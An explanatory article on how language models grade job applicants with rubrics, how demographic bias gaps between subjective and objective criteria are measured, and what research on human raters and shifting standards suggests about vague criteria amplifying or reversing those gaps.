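# Subjective Grading Criteria and Demographic Bias in Language-Model Evaluations of People

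## How language models grade people, and how bias in the grades is measured

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to respond to written instructions with text. Employers and universities now use such models to grade people, mostly job applicants, from documents like résumés and personal statements. The model is given a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually with a scale for each. Some criteria, such as knowledge of a required programming language, refer to things any careful reader could find in the document. Others, such as "cultural fit", don't specify what to look for. People who study hiring have long suspected that vague criteria let human graders' prejudices affect their scores, and there is now a similar concern about models. If this is true of models, the scores of two résumés that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or gender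 should differ more on cultural fit than on skills.

### From a résumé to a score

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, used two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, to screen CVs. For each applicant, the model receives one block of text containing an instruction (the model is an assistant that screens applicants for recruiters), the job description, the CV and the rubric. The rubric has seven scored criteria, and each point on each scale has an anchor, a description of what earns that score. For required skills, 0 means that none appear in the CV, 2 that about half do, and 4 that all do. The model returns one score per criterion in a fixed, machine-readable format.

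Ordinary arithmetic does the rest. Software divides each level by the top level of its scale, which gives a number $a_k$ between 0 and 1 for criterion $k$, and takes a weighted average:

$$S = 100\cdot\frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The weights $w_k$ are 30 for required skills, 25 for relevant experience, 15 for seniority, 10 each for field of work and preferred skills, and 5 each for education and for how specifically the CV describes similar work. Preferred skills and education are left out of both sums when the job description doesn't mention them. When all seven criteria are included, dropping one step on required skills lowers the score by 7.5 points out of 100, while dropping one step on education lowers it by less than 2. Applicants for a job are ranked by $S$, and the top five make the shortlist.

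Other systems leave more to the model. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) prompts the model to score content, structure and language from 0 to 10, and then to give a verdict of high or low quality "without relying on any fixed formula or threshold", so nobody can recompute the verdict from the scores. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), the model supplies the final score itself, and every applicant at or above the median counts as selected. A model can also rank several résumés in one prompt, but the order in which they appear can then affect the result. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) avoids this by scoring each résumé separately and comparing the scores afterwards.

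Rubrics also differ in their level of detail. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish holistic rubrics, which give one overall grade, from analytic rubrics, which give a score for each criterion, and atomic rubrics, which break everything into yes-or-no questions. Comparing bias between criteria requires at least an analytic rubric, because a single overall grade doesn't show which criterion accounts for a difference. Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *Beyond the Resumé*, write such a rubric as a table with a row for each criterion, a column for each level and an anchor in every cell. They want each anchor to describe something that could be false of an applicant, avoid strongly subjective qualifiers, and not combine qualities that can occur separately.

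### Three meanings of "subjective"

A criterion is objective if it specifies evidence that different raters could check in the document, and subjective if the rater must decide what counts as evidence. The difference is one of degree, because even "most required skills appear" takes some judgement when the advert asks for statistics and the CV mentions data analysis.

People call a criterion "subjective" when it is undefined, when it concerns an inner trait that no document shows directly, or when nobody has shown that it relates to job performance. A criterion can have one of these problems without the others.

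Suppose a transcription firm grades typing as "weak, adequate or strong". The applicant's CV lists their speed in words per minute, which matters for the work. The criterion lacks only a definition of "strong", which could be given in one line. The cultural-fit criterion in *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) has a larger gap of the same kind, because the rubric includes fit with the company's culture but never describes that culture.

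Rubrics with better definitions can still grade inner traits, as one from Purdue University shows. In 2026 the university used GPT-5.2 to score about 1,200 statements from applicants to a summer research programme, under the headings Passion, Clarity of Purpose and Resilience. An older rubric, written for human graders, gave the top mark for motivation only to applicants who showed "contagious enthusiasm". Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*, describe how the programme replaced such wording with things a reader can point to. An applicant now gets one point for mentioning either an interest in science and engineering or a reason for continuing in it, and two points for mentioning both, though the top anchor still asks for "clear enthusiasm". They found that the model graded more consistently this way, but they ran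 no systematic comparison with human scores. The top mark for one of the resilience criteria requires a "prolonged personal challenge due to societal issues" and perseverance through it. Two readers can probably agree on whether an essay contains such a story, but they would still be guessing whether its writer is more resilient than someone who kept a similar story private. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty in grading interviews for soft skills, which lie "embedded indirectly within a candidate's narrative".

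Whether a criterion predicts job performance is a separate question from whether it is well defined. With a fifty-item extraversion questionnaire and a printed scoring key, every scorer reaches the same number, and people who take it twice get nearly the same result. But if introverts do the job just as well, the scale is useless for hiring. Counting spelling mistakes on a welder's CV may have the same fault, even though it doesn't measure personality. Research on language models seldom tests whether criteria predict job performance. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) credit a model with "criterion validity" when it picks the résumé that meets more of the advertised qualifications, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in 96% of their pairs. Their test doesn't show whether those qualifications make for better employees.

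Criteria raise suspicion of bias mainly when they lack definitions or require guesses about character, because the grader then has to supply what is missing. Criteria with no proven link to the job can do a separate harm, even when every group gets the same scores.

### The paired résumé test

To measure bias, researchers make two versions of a résumé that differ only in a demographic cue and have a language model score both. A demographic cue is any detail that suggests a person's race, gender or other group, such as a name, pronoun or club membership. The method comes from correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers matched fictitious applications and count the replies. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) used it to test language models on applications for teaching posts in a large public school district, and found moderate race and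 gender disparities.

Write $x_i^g$ for document $i$ with the cues of group $g$, and $s_k(x)$ for the score of document $x$ on criterion $k$. The bias gap on criterion $k$ between groups $g$ and $h$ is the average difference over $n$ matched documents:

$$B_k(g,h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s_k(x_i^g) - s_k(x_i^h)\right]$$

A positive gap favours $g$. The same average gap can hide very different numbers of changed scores. If 10 résumés out of 100 score one point higher as $g$ and the other 90 score the same in both versions, the gap is 0.1. If 30 score one point higher and 20 score one point lower, the gap is also 0.1, but the name has changed 50 scores instead of 10.

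The choice of demographic cue matters a good deal. Ul Haq and colleagues insert a single line at the top of the CV, either a plain statement ("Ethnicity: White") or only a name. This isolates the cue, but real résumés reveal more. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 2,484 résumés twelve versions, for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name and honorific, pronouns, a clause on affiliations and languages, and descriptive words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Across five models, each prompted to act as two kinds of recruiter, the male versions always received the higher average salary estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In a follow-up that separated the cues, the name, honorific and pronouns accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap wherever their effect was detectable, and the descriptive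 words accounted for the rest. Keita and colleagues point out that names also signal education, income and citizenship, so a gap between two names may not be due to race alone.

A language model's grades can vary even when a candidate's qualifications and demographics stay the same. Ul Haq and colleagues report that, across seven runs on the same CVs, total scores had a standard deviation of 4.1 points out of 100 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When Chen and Xiao changed the wording or layout of synthetic résumés but not the qualifications, small open models reversed between 29% and 46% of their decisions about which of two candidates was better. A paired test therefore needs a baseline in which the same documents are scored again, either unchanged or with a change unrelated to demographics.

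### Comparing the gap on two criteria

Amplification means that the bias gap is larger on a subjective criterion than on an objective one, for the same documents and on comparable scales. With $a$ for the subjective criterion and $b$ for the objective one, the condition is

$$\frac{|B_a(g,h)|}{\sigma_a} > \frac{|B_b(g,h)|}{\sigma_b}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of scores on criterion $k$ across the applicants.

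The division is needed even when both criteria run from 1 to 5, because models use more of some scales than others. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), several models graded customer-service work on five such scales, and for most of the models, the scores for following company policy were the highest and varied the least. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) has an extreme case, a spelling criterion on which every rating in the language-model group was the maximum. When every rating is the same, the gap between demographic groups is zero even if the grader is biased.

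Comparing raw score gaps between groups can mislead when some criteria have more widely spread scores than others. Suppose a model gives nearly everyone a 4 on skill relevance, with a standard deviation of 0.25, but its cultural-fit scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the raw gap is 0.1 on skill relevance and 0.2 on cultural fit, cultural fit looks twice as biased. Dividing each gap by its criterion's standard deviation gives 0.4 for skill relevance and 0.2 for cultural fit, so skill relevance has the larger standardized gap.

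Scores from different models are also not interchangeable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared model graders on student essays and found that their average severity differed by 15–33% of the score range, while pairs of trained humans differed by 0.7–1.0%. On one Brazilian exam, the models also used a narrower range of scores than the human graders, scoring the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below.

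Dividing the gap by the spread of scores is only a partial fix, because the spread depends on who applied and random noise inflates it, which makes an erratic criterion look fairer than it is. Taking absolute values has the opposite effect, because a noisier criterion tends to show a larger raw gap. Even when names have no effect on the scores, the expected absolute gap is about 0.8 times its standard error. For 50 pairs, that is 0.11 if the score differences have a standard deviation of one point, and 0.03 if the standard deviation is 0.3. When one overall impression pulls all the scores together (the halo effect), a bias that began in one criterion can also appear in the others and hide the contrast between them. It is therefore sensible to report raw gaps, spreads and repeat-run noise together.

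### Larger, stereotyped, or decisive

A larger gap on cultural fit would establish only amplification. People often also claim that the gap follows a known stereotype and that it changes who is selected, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Amplification uses absolute values, so it doesn't show which group a gap favours, and with current models this can't safely be assumed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) showed fourteen models about 24,000 pairs of profiles that differed only in a distinctively Black or White name, and asked whether to call each candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended calling candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, much as American employers have done in field experiments. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Researchers who call a gap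 a stereotype should be able to say which stereotype, and ideally should have named it beforehand.

Whether a small difference in scores changes who is selected depends on where the cut-off falls. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, scored from 1 to 5 in half points, and an employer interviews everyone with an average of at least 4.0. An applicant who gets 4 on every criterion gets an interview. If the model gives the same applicant 3.5 for cultural fit under a different name, the average drops to 3.9 and the applicant doesn't get an interview. An applicant whose average drops from 4.6 to 4.5 still gets one.

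If that 0.1 penalty applies to a hundred applicants who need a 4.0 for an interview, the number who lose their interviews depends on how many would otherwise have scored exactly 4.0. That might be two applicants, or thirty if the model gives mostly 4s, but the average gap is the same in both cases.

The gap between groups' average scores can be a poor guide to the gap in their selection rates, even when the scores come from real models. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, simulated selection with ten open models and compared the two gaps. The correlation was 0.89 for essay grading but only 0.13 for résumé screening, where the scores were far more lopsided. Those models are now old and small, but lopsided scores can still cause the same mismatch. A more direct test is to count who gets picked. Castleman and colleagues reason that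 when a model must choose between two equally qualified applicants from different groups, each group should be chosen about half the time.

Changes in who gets selected also need to be compared with the changes caused by rerunning the model. Adding a demographic line to a CV displaced between 24.5% and 50% of GPT-6 Luna's shortlisted candidates from the top five, but rerunning the model without that change displaced 29.6%, partly because its coarse scores left many applicants tied at the cut-off. Ul Haq and colleagues found no statistically significant average gap for either GPT-6 model, though Luna's scores were so unstable that a small gap could easily have gone undetected. They also tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities instead of text and hardly varies between runs. Its average gaps never exceeded 0.37 points out of 100, but a demographic cue still displaced up to 8.2% of its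 shortlisted candidates, compared with 2.9% from rerunning alone, a difference of about three CVs across all eleven jobs.

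## What studies of human raters found about vague criteria

Psychologists and sociologists studied how people apply vague criteria long before language models were used to grade people. Some of their experiments suggest that a defined rubric shrinks the gap between groups, but others suggest that a rater's stereotypes are harder to see in vague words than in precise units.

### Quinn's grading experiment

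David Quinn, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, ran the experiment that comes closest to a test of amplification in people, and described it in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. He recruited American schoolteachers through a survey company, and 1,549 completed the main tasks. Each teacher read one of two versions of a short handwritten story about a weekend, supposedly by a boy in second grade (about seven years old). The versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, which was Dashawn in one, suggesting a Black family, and Connor in the other, suggesting a white one.

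The teachers graded the story twice. They first used a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no guidance on whether to consider qualities such as spelling, organisation or creativity. On the next screen, they used a four-point rubric that covered only how well the writer recounts an event, from failing to recount one to a "well-elaborated recount". They could not return to the first screen.

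Education Next (2021) reports percentages adjusted for the teachers' backgrounds. On the grade-level scale, 30.6% of teachers rated the Dashawn story at grade level or above, compared with 35.3% for the Connor story, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. On the rubric, 36.4% said the Dashawn story recounted an event with at least some detail, compared with 37.0% for the Connor story.

These results are less decisive than they seem. With roughly 775 teachers per version, each gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the 4.7-point gap is only just statistically significant. The 0.6-point gap on the rubric is compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 4 points in Dashawn's favour to 5 points in Connor's, so the rubric may have removed the bias or barely reduced it. Whether vague criteria amplify bias depends on the difference between the two gaps, which is 4.1 points. If each teacher's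 two ratings correlate at 0.5, that difference also has a standard error of about 2.4 points and is not statistically significant.

The design leaves other explanations open too. Quinn had every teacher use the vague scale first so that the rubric's wording couldn't influence that rating, but this meant teachers always applied the rubric on a second, perhaps more careful, reading. He also couldn't rule out an effect from the scales' different lengths. The rubric was more precise than the vague scale, but it also asked about something narrower. A teacher who expects worse spelling from a Black pupil can act on that when grading the whole story, but has little reason to when asked only whether the story recounts an event. A vague question about storytelling might therefore have produced no gap either.

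Quinn also measured the teachers' racial attitudes. An implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair faces with words such as "competent", gave valid scores for 675 teachers, who on average linked white pupils with competence more readily. But neither the teachers with stronger associations nor those who reported warmer feelings towards white Americans showed a larger grading gap on either scale. Some such link ought to appear if teachers rely on stereotypes when a criterion is vague. Quinn points out that the test's validity is disputed and that his sample may have been too small. These caveats are fair, but his data still don't support the proposed cause.

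In comparisons that Quinn calls exploratory, the gap varied with teachers' race and gender. White teachers were 8 points less likely to put the Dashawn story at grade level, and women about 7 points less likely, while men and teachers of colour showed no clear gap. With the rubric, the gap fell to 0.6 points among white teachers and 3 points among women. The gap among women was no longer statistically significant, but it was still two fifths of its original size.

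Teachers in the experiment had never met the child, and evidence from real classrooms is mixed. Zhu (2024), in *New Findings on Racial Bias in Teachers’ Evaluations of Student Achievement*, used records of public school pupils in North Carolina from 2007 to 2013. At the end of each year, teachers rated every pupil's mastery of maths and reading from 1 to 4, before they knew the results of the state's multiple-choice tests. A simple comparison gives the familiar result that teachers rated Black pupils lower than white classmates with the same test score.

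Zhu shows that this comparison is misleading because test scores are partly luck. If one group's average achievement is lower, its members who reach a given score are more likely to have been lucky, so even a fair teacher would rate them a little lower than others with that score. When Zhu corrected for this using the pupils' other test results, such as those from earlier years, the gap reversed. Teachers were 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points more likely to call a Black pupil proficient in maths than a white classmate with the same underlying test achievement, and 0.6 to 3.2 points more likely in reading.

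The tests may be biased against Black pupils, or teachers may be generous to them because it seems the acceptable thing to do. Zhu couldn't tell which explanation was right. The task was also better defined than Quinn's first scale, because the four levels had short definitions and the state told teachers to judge only mastery. Still, teachers who know their pupils don't always mark Black children down, even when the final judgement is theirs. In Brazil, by contrast, a negative gap remained after a similar correction, at about half its original size.

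### Where the rater's own standard comes from

Quinn's experiment shows that a gap can shrink when a rubric replaces an open question, but it doesn't show what standards raters used without a definition. Rivera (2012) studied this question in hiring. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, she interviewed 120 professionals who recruited for elite American law firms, investment banks and consulting firms, 40 in each industry, and spent nine months inside one firm's recruiting department.

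These firms required their interviewers to assess "fit", which most of the interviewers she spoke to took to mean similarity to existing employees in leisure pursuits, background and manner. Fit had little to do with how someone worked, and client skills had a separate heading, "polish". About four fifths of the interviewers used some version of an "airplane test", judging whether they would enjoy being stuck at an airport with the applicant.

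Because no firm had defined fit, the same evidence could count for or against an applicant. Rivera showed recruiters invented résumés, including one for "Blake", who played lacrosse and squash and rowed. A hiring manager at a law firm that considered itself "scrappy" rejected him for those hobbies, despite his good enough grades and relevant work experience. A manager at an old-fashioned investment bank picked him because of them. Many interviewers used themselves as the measure of fit, reasoning that anyone who fitted with them would fit with the firm.

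The same habit affected criteria that sound more concrete. All the firms wanted evidence of "drive", and evaluators who had been college athletes treated varsity sport as evidence of it. One such consultant ranked the two athletes among the invented applicants first and second, and rejected others with higher grades from more prestigious universities. One banker admitted that when he really got on with an applicant, he skipped the numerical questions to avoid seeing them struggle. This is an unusually deliberate form of the halo effect, and it means that a vague criterion can weaken the evidence for a precise one.

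When Rivera asked interviewers to rank their criteria, fit came first for 30 of the 40 in law, 26 of the 40 in banking and 16 of the 40 in consulting. Rivera's explanation is that interviewers relied less on fit when they had a performance to judge. Law firms relied on conversation, banks added some elementary finance questions, and consulting firms gave each applicant a business problem to work through for 20 to 30 minutes. The nature of the work does not explain the order, since new consultants have the most teamwork and client contact and new lawyers the least.

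Rivera argues against reading her findings as evidence of racial or gender bias. Shared culture mattered just as much when interviewer and applicant were of the same race and sex. At the firm she observed, women and ethnic minorities were hired at higher rates than male and white applicants, and the women who applied were more likely than the men to be competitive athletes. She didn't sit in on the interviews, and her invented résumés differed in several ways at once, so they can't isolate the effect of any one detail. She documents that interviewers interpret an undefined criterion according to their own tastes. Whether this widens a demographic gap depends on how those tastes are distributed between groups, and among graduates of elite universities they were only loosely linked to race and sex. Interests such as squash and rowing may have been more closely linked to family income.

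Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, found a demographic effect with a different kind of vagueness, about which qualifications a job requires. Their participants evaluated a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some read about an applicant with street experience and little formal education, and others read about an educated applicant with little street experience. Participants gave the man and the woman equal credit for their strengths, but they rated education as more important to the job when the male applicant was the educated one. For a professorship in women's studies, a job that people associate with women, participants chose criteria that favored the female applicant instead.

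In a further experiment, participants had to commit to the importance of each criterion before they learned the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared. This is stronger causal evidence than Rivera's interviews, since the experimenters changed only the timing of the commitment. But it concerns how criteria are weighted rather than how vague they are. "Formally educated" is easy to check, and participants could still favour a male applicant by deciding how much it should count after learning his gender. A rubric prevents this if it fixes the weights, even when some of its criteria are vague, but not if it only makes the criteria precise.

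### Structured interviews

Employers have long used structured interviews as a remedy for the kind of interviewing that Rivera describes. Every applicant gets the same questions, and interviewers score each answer on a scale agreed beforehand. *Racial Group Differences in Employment Interview Evaluations* (Allen Huffcutt and Philip Roth, 1998) combined 31 studies and found that Black and Hispanic applicants scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below white applicants on average. The difference was smaller in highly structured interviews than in loosely structured ones.

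*Are Highly Structured Job Interviews Resistant to Demographic Similarity Effects?* (Julie McCarthy, Chad Van Iddekinge and Michael Campion, 2010) examined nearly 20,000 applicants for a managerial job at one large organisation. Scores in the organisation's structured interviews were not associated with the applicant's race or gender, or with whether the interviewer shared them.

These results favour structured interviews, but it is hard to say which part of the structure is responsible. Structured interviews change the questions, the evidence and the scale together, and often the interviewers' training too. Organisations that use them may also differ from others in ways that affect the results.

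Structure doesn't guarantee a small difference either. In an assessment centre, applicants carry out simulated work tasks while assessors observe and rate them. Many people in the field believed that these ratings differed little between groups until Dean, Bobko and Roth (2008) combined the available data in *Ethnic and gender subgroup differences in assessment center ratings*. Black applicants scored 0.52 standard deviations below white applicants, about twice the average difference in interviews. Hispanic applicants scored 0.28 below white applicants, about the same as in interviews. The exercises may pick up real differences in preparation that a friendly conversation misses, or the assessors may be biased. A difference between the average scores of two groups of real people can't show which explanation is right. Bobko and Roth (2013), in *Reviewing, Categorizing, and Analyzing the Literature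 on Black-White Mean Differences*, add that there is confusion even about the size of such differences, because the published estimates are prone to distortion.

### Ratings and records of job performance

The same difficulty affects the much larger body of research on job performance. Some organisations measure performance by counting output or absences or by testing knowledge, and others ask supervisors to judge it. If judgement introduces bias, the difference between Black and white employees should be larger in supervisors' ratings than in the counts and test scores.

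*A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006) reviews three earlier meta-analyses that made this comparison, by J. Kevin Ford and colleagues (1986), Greg Chung-Yan and Steven Cronshaw (2002), and Philip Roth and colleagues (2003). The differences below are measured in standard deviations, and a positive number means that white employees scored higher on average.

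| Meta-analysis | Aspect of performance | Objective measure | Subjective rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | All measures | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Ford and colleagues | Output, accidents, complaints | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Ford and colleagues | Training and job knowledge | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Ford and colleagues | Absence | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Chung-Yan and Cronshaw | Overall performance | 0.12 | 0.30 |
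| Roth and colleagues | Quantity of work | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Roth and colleagues | Quality of work | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Roth and colleagues | Job knowledge | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Roth and colleagues | Absence | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Chung-Yan and Cronshaw found what the theory predicts, a difference two and a half times as large in ratings as in objective measures. In Roth and colleagues' data, the difference is larger in the objective measure on every line, and more than three times as large for job knowledge. Some of these averages come from very little data. The objective figure for quantity of work combines three studies, and the subjective figure for job knowledge combines four. But Ford and colleagues also found a larger difference in objective measures of training and job knowledge than in subjective ones, using sixteen studies of each kind.

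A smaller difference in ratings doesn't show that the raters were fair, or that they were correcting for anything. It is also what inattentive raters would produce. If a supervisor's ratings depend on a worker's group only through what the worker actually knows, and correlate at $r$ with a test of that knowledge, then approximately

$$d_{\text{rating}} = r \cdot d_{\text{test}}$$

where each $d$ is a group difference in standard deviations. With a difference of 0.55 on the test, a correlation of 0.27 would be enough to give the observed 0.15 in the ratings, without any bias in either direction. Supervisors who mark Black employees up to avoid legal trouble, which researchers have also suggested, would produce the same pattern. So would prejudiced supervisors whose ratings were noisy enough.

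Noise can't explain Chung-Yan and Cronshaw's result, because noise only shrinks differences. The ratings reflected something related to race that the objective measures didn't capture. It could be bias or parts of the job that nobody measures.

In an earlier meta-analysis by Kraiger and Ford (1985), white raters scored white employees 0.37 standard deviations higher than Black employees, and Black raters scored Black employees 0.45 standard deviations higher than white employees. If ratings recorded only performance, the rater's race shouldn't matter. However, the two groups of raters weren't necessarily judging the same people, and only 14 studies had Black raters, compared with 74 with white raters.

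Kraiger and Ford (1990), in *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, combined 25 studies and found that supervisors' ratings followed measured work performance more closely for Black employees than for white employees. White employees' ratings may have depended more on other things, such as how well they got on with the supervisor.

Vaguer criteria don't reliably show larger differences either. White employees had a bigger advantage in ratings of core job tasks (0.37) than in ratings of contextual performance (0.27), such as helping colleagues and doing more than the job requires. In a large study of American soldiers, white soldiers received higher ratings for technical skill and effort and for personal discipline, while Black soldiers received higher ratings for military bearing, which seems the most impressionistic of the three. McKay and McDaniel's own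 meta-analysis, then the largest on the subject, found an overall difference of 0.27. The difference varied most with the type of performance and with how strongly a measure correlates with cognitive test scores, on which the two groups' averages differ.

None of these differences is a bias gap, because the studies didn't compare otherwise identical employees. The objective records aren't neutral either, since a manager can lower someone's sales figures by assigning them a poor territory.

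### Shifting standards

The most serious challenge to the suspicion about vague criteria comes from experiments in which raters judge matched people. Monica Biernat, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, and her colleagues argue that words like "tall" and "competent" imply a comparison, and that raters often compare a person with others in the same group. Biernat explains the idea in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. For example, a woman of five foot eleven is very tall compared with other women. In one experiment, people judged a set of women and men to be equally "tall" but gave the men greater heights in feet and inches. In another, people called women "more financially successful" than men they believed earned more.

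Similarly, participants judged a woman applying to be chief of staff more "competent" than an otherwise identical man, but estimated that she had less skill when they had to answer in objective terms. Biernat and Manis tested the model in four studies in 1994, using gender or racial stereotypes about competence, verbal ability and athletic ability. Again, raters' stereotypes showed up on scales with a common unit but tended to be hidden on subjective scales. An employer who saw only the subjective ratings might conclude that the raters had no stereotypes, or that they favoured women.

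A little algebra shows how one rater can do both. Suppose that a document supports a level of skill $x$, and that the rater expects the level $m_g$ from members of group $g$. Two things can happen between the document and the score. The rater's impression may drift towards the expectation, by a fraction $\lambda$ of the distance, which gives a perceived level of

$$p_g = (1-\lambda)x + \lambda m_g$$

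The rater may then report that impression relative to the group, by subtracting a fraction $\sigma$ of the expected level:

$$r_g = p_g - \sigma m_g$$

For two identical documents from groups $g$ and $h$, the difference in reported scores is

$$r_g - r_h = (\lambda - \sigma)(m_g - m_h)$$

Raters can't shift the standard on a scale of inches or dollars, so $\sigma$ is zero and the gap follows the stereotype. On a scale of adjectives, $\sigma$ can be larger than $\lambda$, which reverses the gap. If $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ are equal, there is no gap, although the rater's impressions of the two people still differ.

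Suppose a rater expects men to score 70 on a skills test and women to score 60, then reads identical résumés from a man and a woman that point to a score of 80. If the rater's impressions shift a fifth of the way towards those expectations, the rater predicts 78 for the man and 76 for the woman. If asked instead how impressive each applicant is, the same rater, with the same beliefs, gives the woman the higher mark, because she is 16 points above expectation and the man is 8 above. The gap was 2 points in the man's favour and is now 8 points in favour of the woman, whose group the rater thinks less able, so the word "impressive" has amplified the gap under a definition of amplification that ignores direction.

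A numerical rating can be as open to interpretation as the word "mediocre" if the ends of the scale are labeled only with words of praise and blame. In *Interpreting and reacting to feedback in stereotype-relevant performance domains*, Biernat and Danaher (2011) gave some of their Black and white students the same marks for an essay, mostly 2s and 3s on a scale from 1 (inadequate) to 7 (outstanding). The two groups found the marks equally negative, but Black students gave lower answers when asked what letter grade and percentage the marks implied. The sample was small, with 59 students including a group that received no marks, and the study concerns how people understand ratings of themselves.

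Numerical ratings can also work as a common scale, as inches do. At a Wall Street law firm, supervisors wrote warmer comments about female junior lawyers than about male ones but gave the women lower numerical ratings, and it was the ratings that counted towards promotion. Supervisors who know that the numbers will decide promotions may be comparing all the juniors with one another, which leaves no room for a separate standard for women.

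Choosing between people has the same effect. On a mixed softball team, women got more cheers than men for hitting a single but were more likely to be benched. Biernat Lab's *Stereotyping and Social Judgment* describes two related thresholds. In work that people associate with men, a woman may need less evidence than a man to be thought minimally competent but more evidence to be thought definitely able. She might then do well in a first screening but badly in the final choice.

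### The criterion and the response scale

Biernat's and Quinn's experiments seem to contradict each other only if "subjective" has a single meaning. Quinn's first question was vague about what to look at, but "grade level" refers to a standard that applies to every second-grader. That standard discouraged teachers from judging the boy against other Black children, so their expectations of him could affect the grade. Biernat's experiments had the opposite combination, since height is a very definite criterion and only the units varied.

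In the algebra above, a vague criterion plausibly raises $\lambda$, because a rater with little agreed evidence falls back on expectations, while an elastic response scale raises $\sigma$. Two of the studies concern the criterion: Rivera's interviews examine what counts as fit, and Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments examine how much education should matter. The work of Biernat and her colleagues concerns the response scale. Quinn's rubric changed both the criterion and the scale, because it named one quality and described each level of it. Structured interviews usually change both too. The comparisons of ratings with personnel records replace the rater with a count or a test, so they are the weakest guide to what better wording would do.

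An experiment could separate the effects of vague criteria and elastic scales by varying both. Raters would judge matched applicants on either a vague criterion or a precise one, and would either describe them with adjectives, which form an elastic scale, or rank them all against each other. If the account above is right, the gap that most closely follows the stereotype should appear when raters rank people on something vague, such as who would fit in best. A precise criterion with an elastic scale, such as "how good is this applicant's French, from poor to excellent?", could show no gap or a reversed one. Most rubrics that ask for cultural fit from 1 to 5 combine a vague criterion with an elastic scale. The two effects then work in opposite directions, so the research on human raters doesn't predict which way the gap will go.

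## How a vague criterion could let stereotypes into a model's score

A language model has no hobbies or colleagues, so it can't judge fit by comparing applicants with itself, as many of Rivera's interviewers did. A vague criterion could still widen the gap between groups in a model's scores in several ways, and could shrink or reverse it in a few others. These mechanisms would produce different results, so experiments can in principle tell them apart.

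### Missing evidence

Most résumés list skills but contain almost nothing about whether someone is adaptable or easy to work with. A model that has to score these traits from 1 to 5 will still return a score, so something other than the résumé must influence it. One possible influence is what the model learned in training about people with similar names or backgrounds.

This would be the same drift towards expectations as in the algebra for human raters. Write $r$ for $1-\lambda$, a number from 0 to 1 for how informative the document is. The score is then a weighted average of $e$, the score that the evidence supports, and $m_g$, the score expected of group $g$:

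$$s_g = r\,e + (1-r)\,m_g$$

For two identical documents, the gap is $(1-r)(m_g - m_h)$. Suppose the expectations for two groups differ by 0.5 points. On a skills criterion the résumé is informative, so $r$ might be 0.9, and the gap is 0.05. On cultural fit $r$ might be 0.3, and the gap is 0.35. If a rubric has four criteria like skills and one like fit, all equally weighted, the gap in the total is 0.11, compared with 0.05 if all five were like skills.

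The weights needn't come from prejudice. If the evidence equals the applicant's true quality plus random error, the most accurate guess gives the evidence a weight of

$$r = \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

Even a grader who cared only about accuracy, and whose expectations about groups were correct, would therefore score identical résumés from different groups differently, which economists call statistical discrimination. Such a grader's scores also vary less when the evidence is poor, with a spread proportional to $\sqrt{r}$. If true quality varies equally on both criteria, dividing each gap by the spread of scores makes the gap on fit about twelve times the gap on skills, instead of seven.

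No study shows that language models compute anything like this average, and the values of $r$ here are invented. But the idea is testable, because it implies that the gap should widen as the document gives less information about the trait.

In the closest test, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked 29 models for hiring decisions in 177 occupations. The candidate profiles explicitly stated gender, race and disability. When a profile lacked work experience, the models penalised women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than other candidates. They also compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that adapts a model to human instructions and norms. Post-training added a penalty of roughly 5% to 7% of the hiring rate for each group when experience was missing.

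This fits the prediction, but work experience is among the most objective kinds of evidence, and the models made one overall decision instead of scoring separate criteria. The models also gave all three groups more credit than others for the same general skills, which the weighted average doesn't predict when $r$ is equal for everyone. Overall, the models favoured women and Black candidates.

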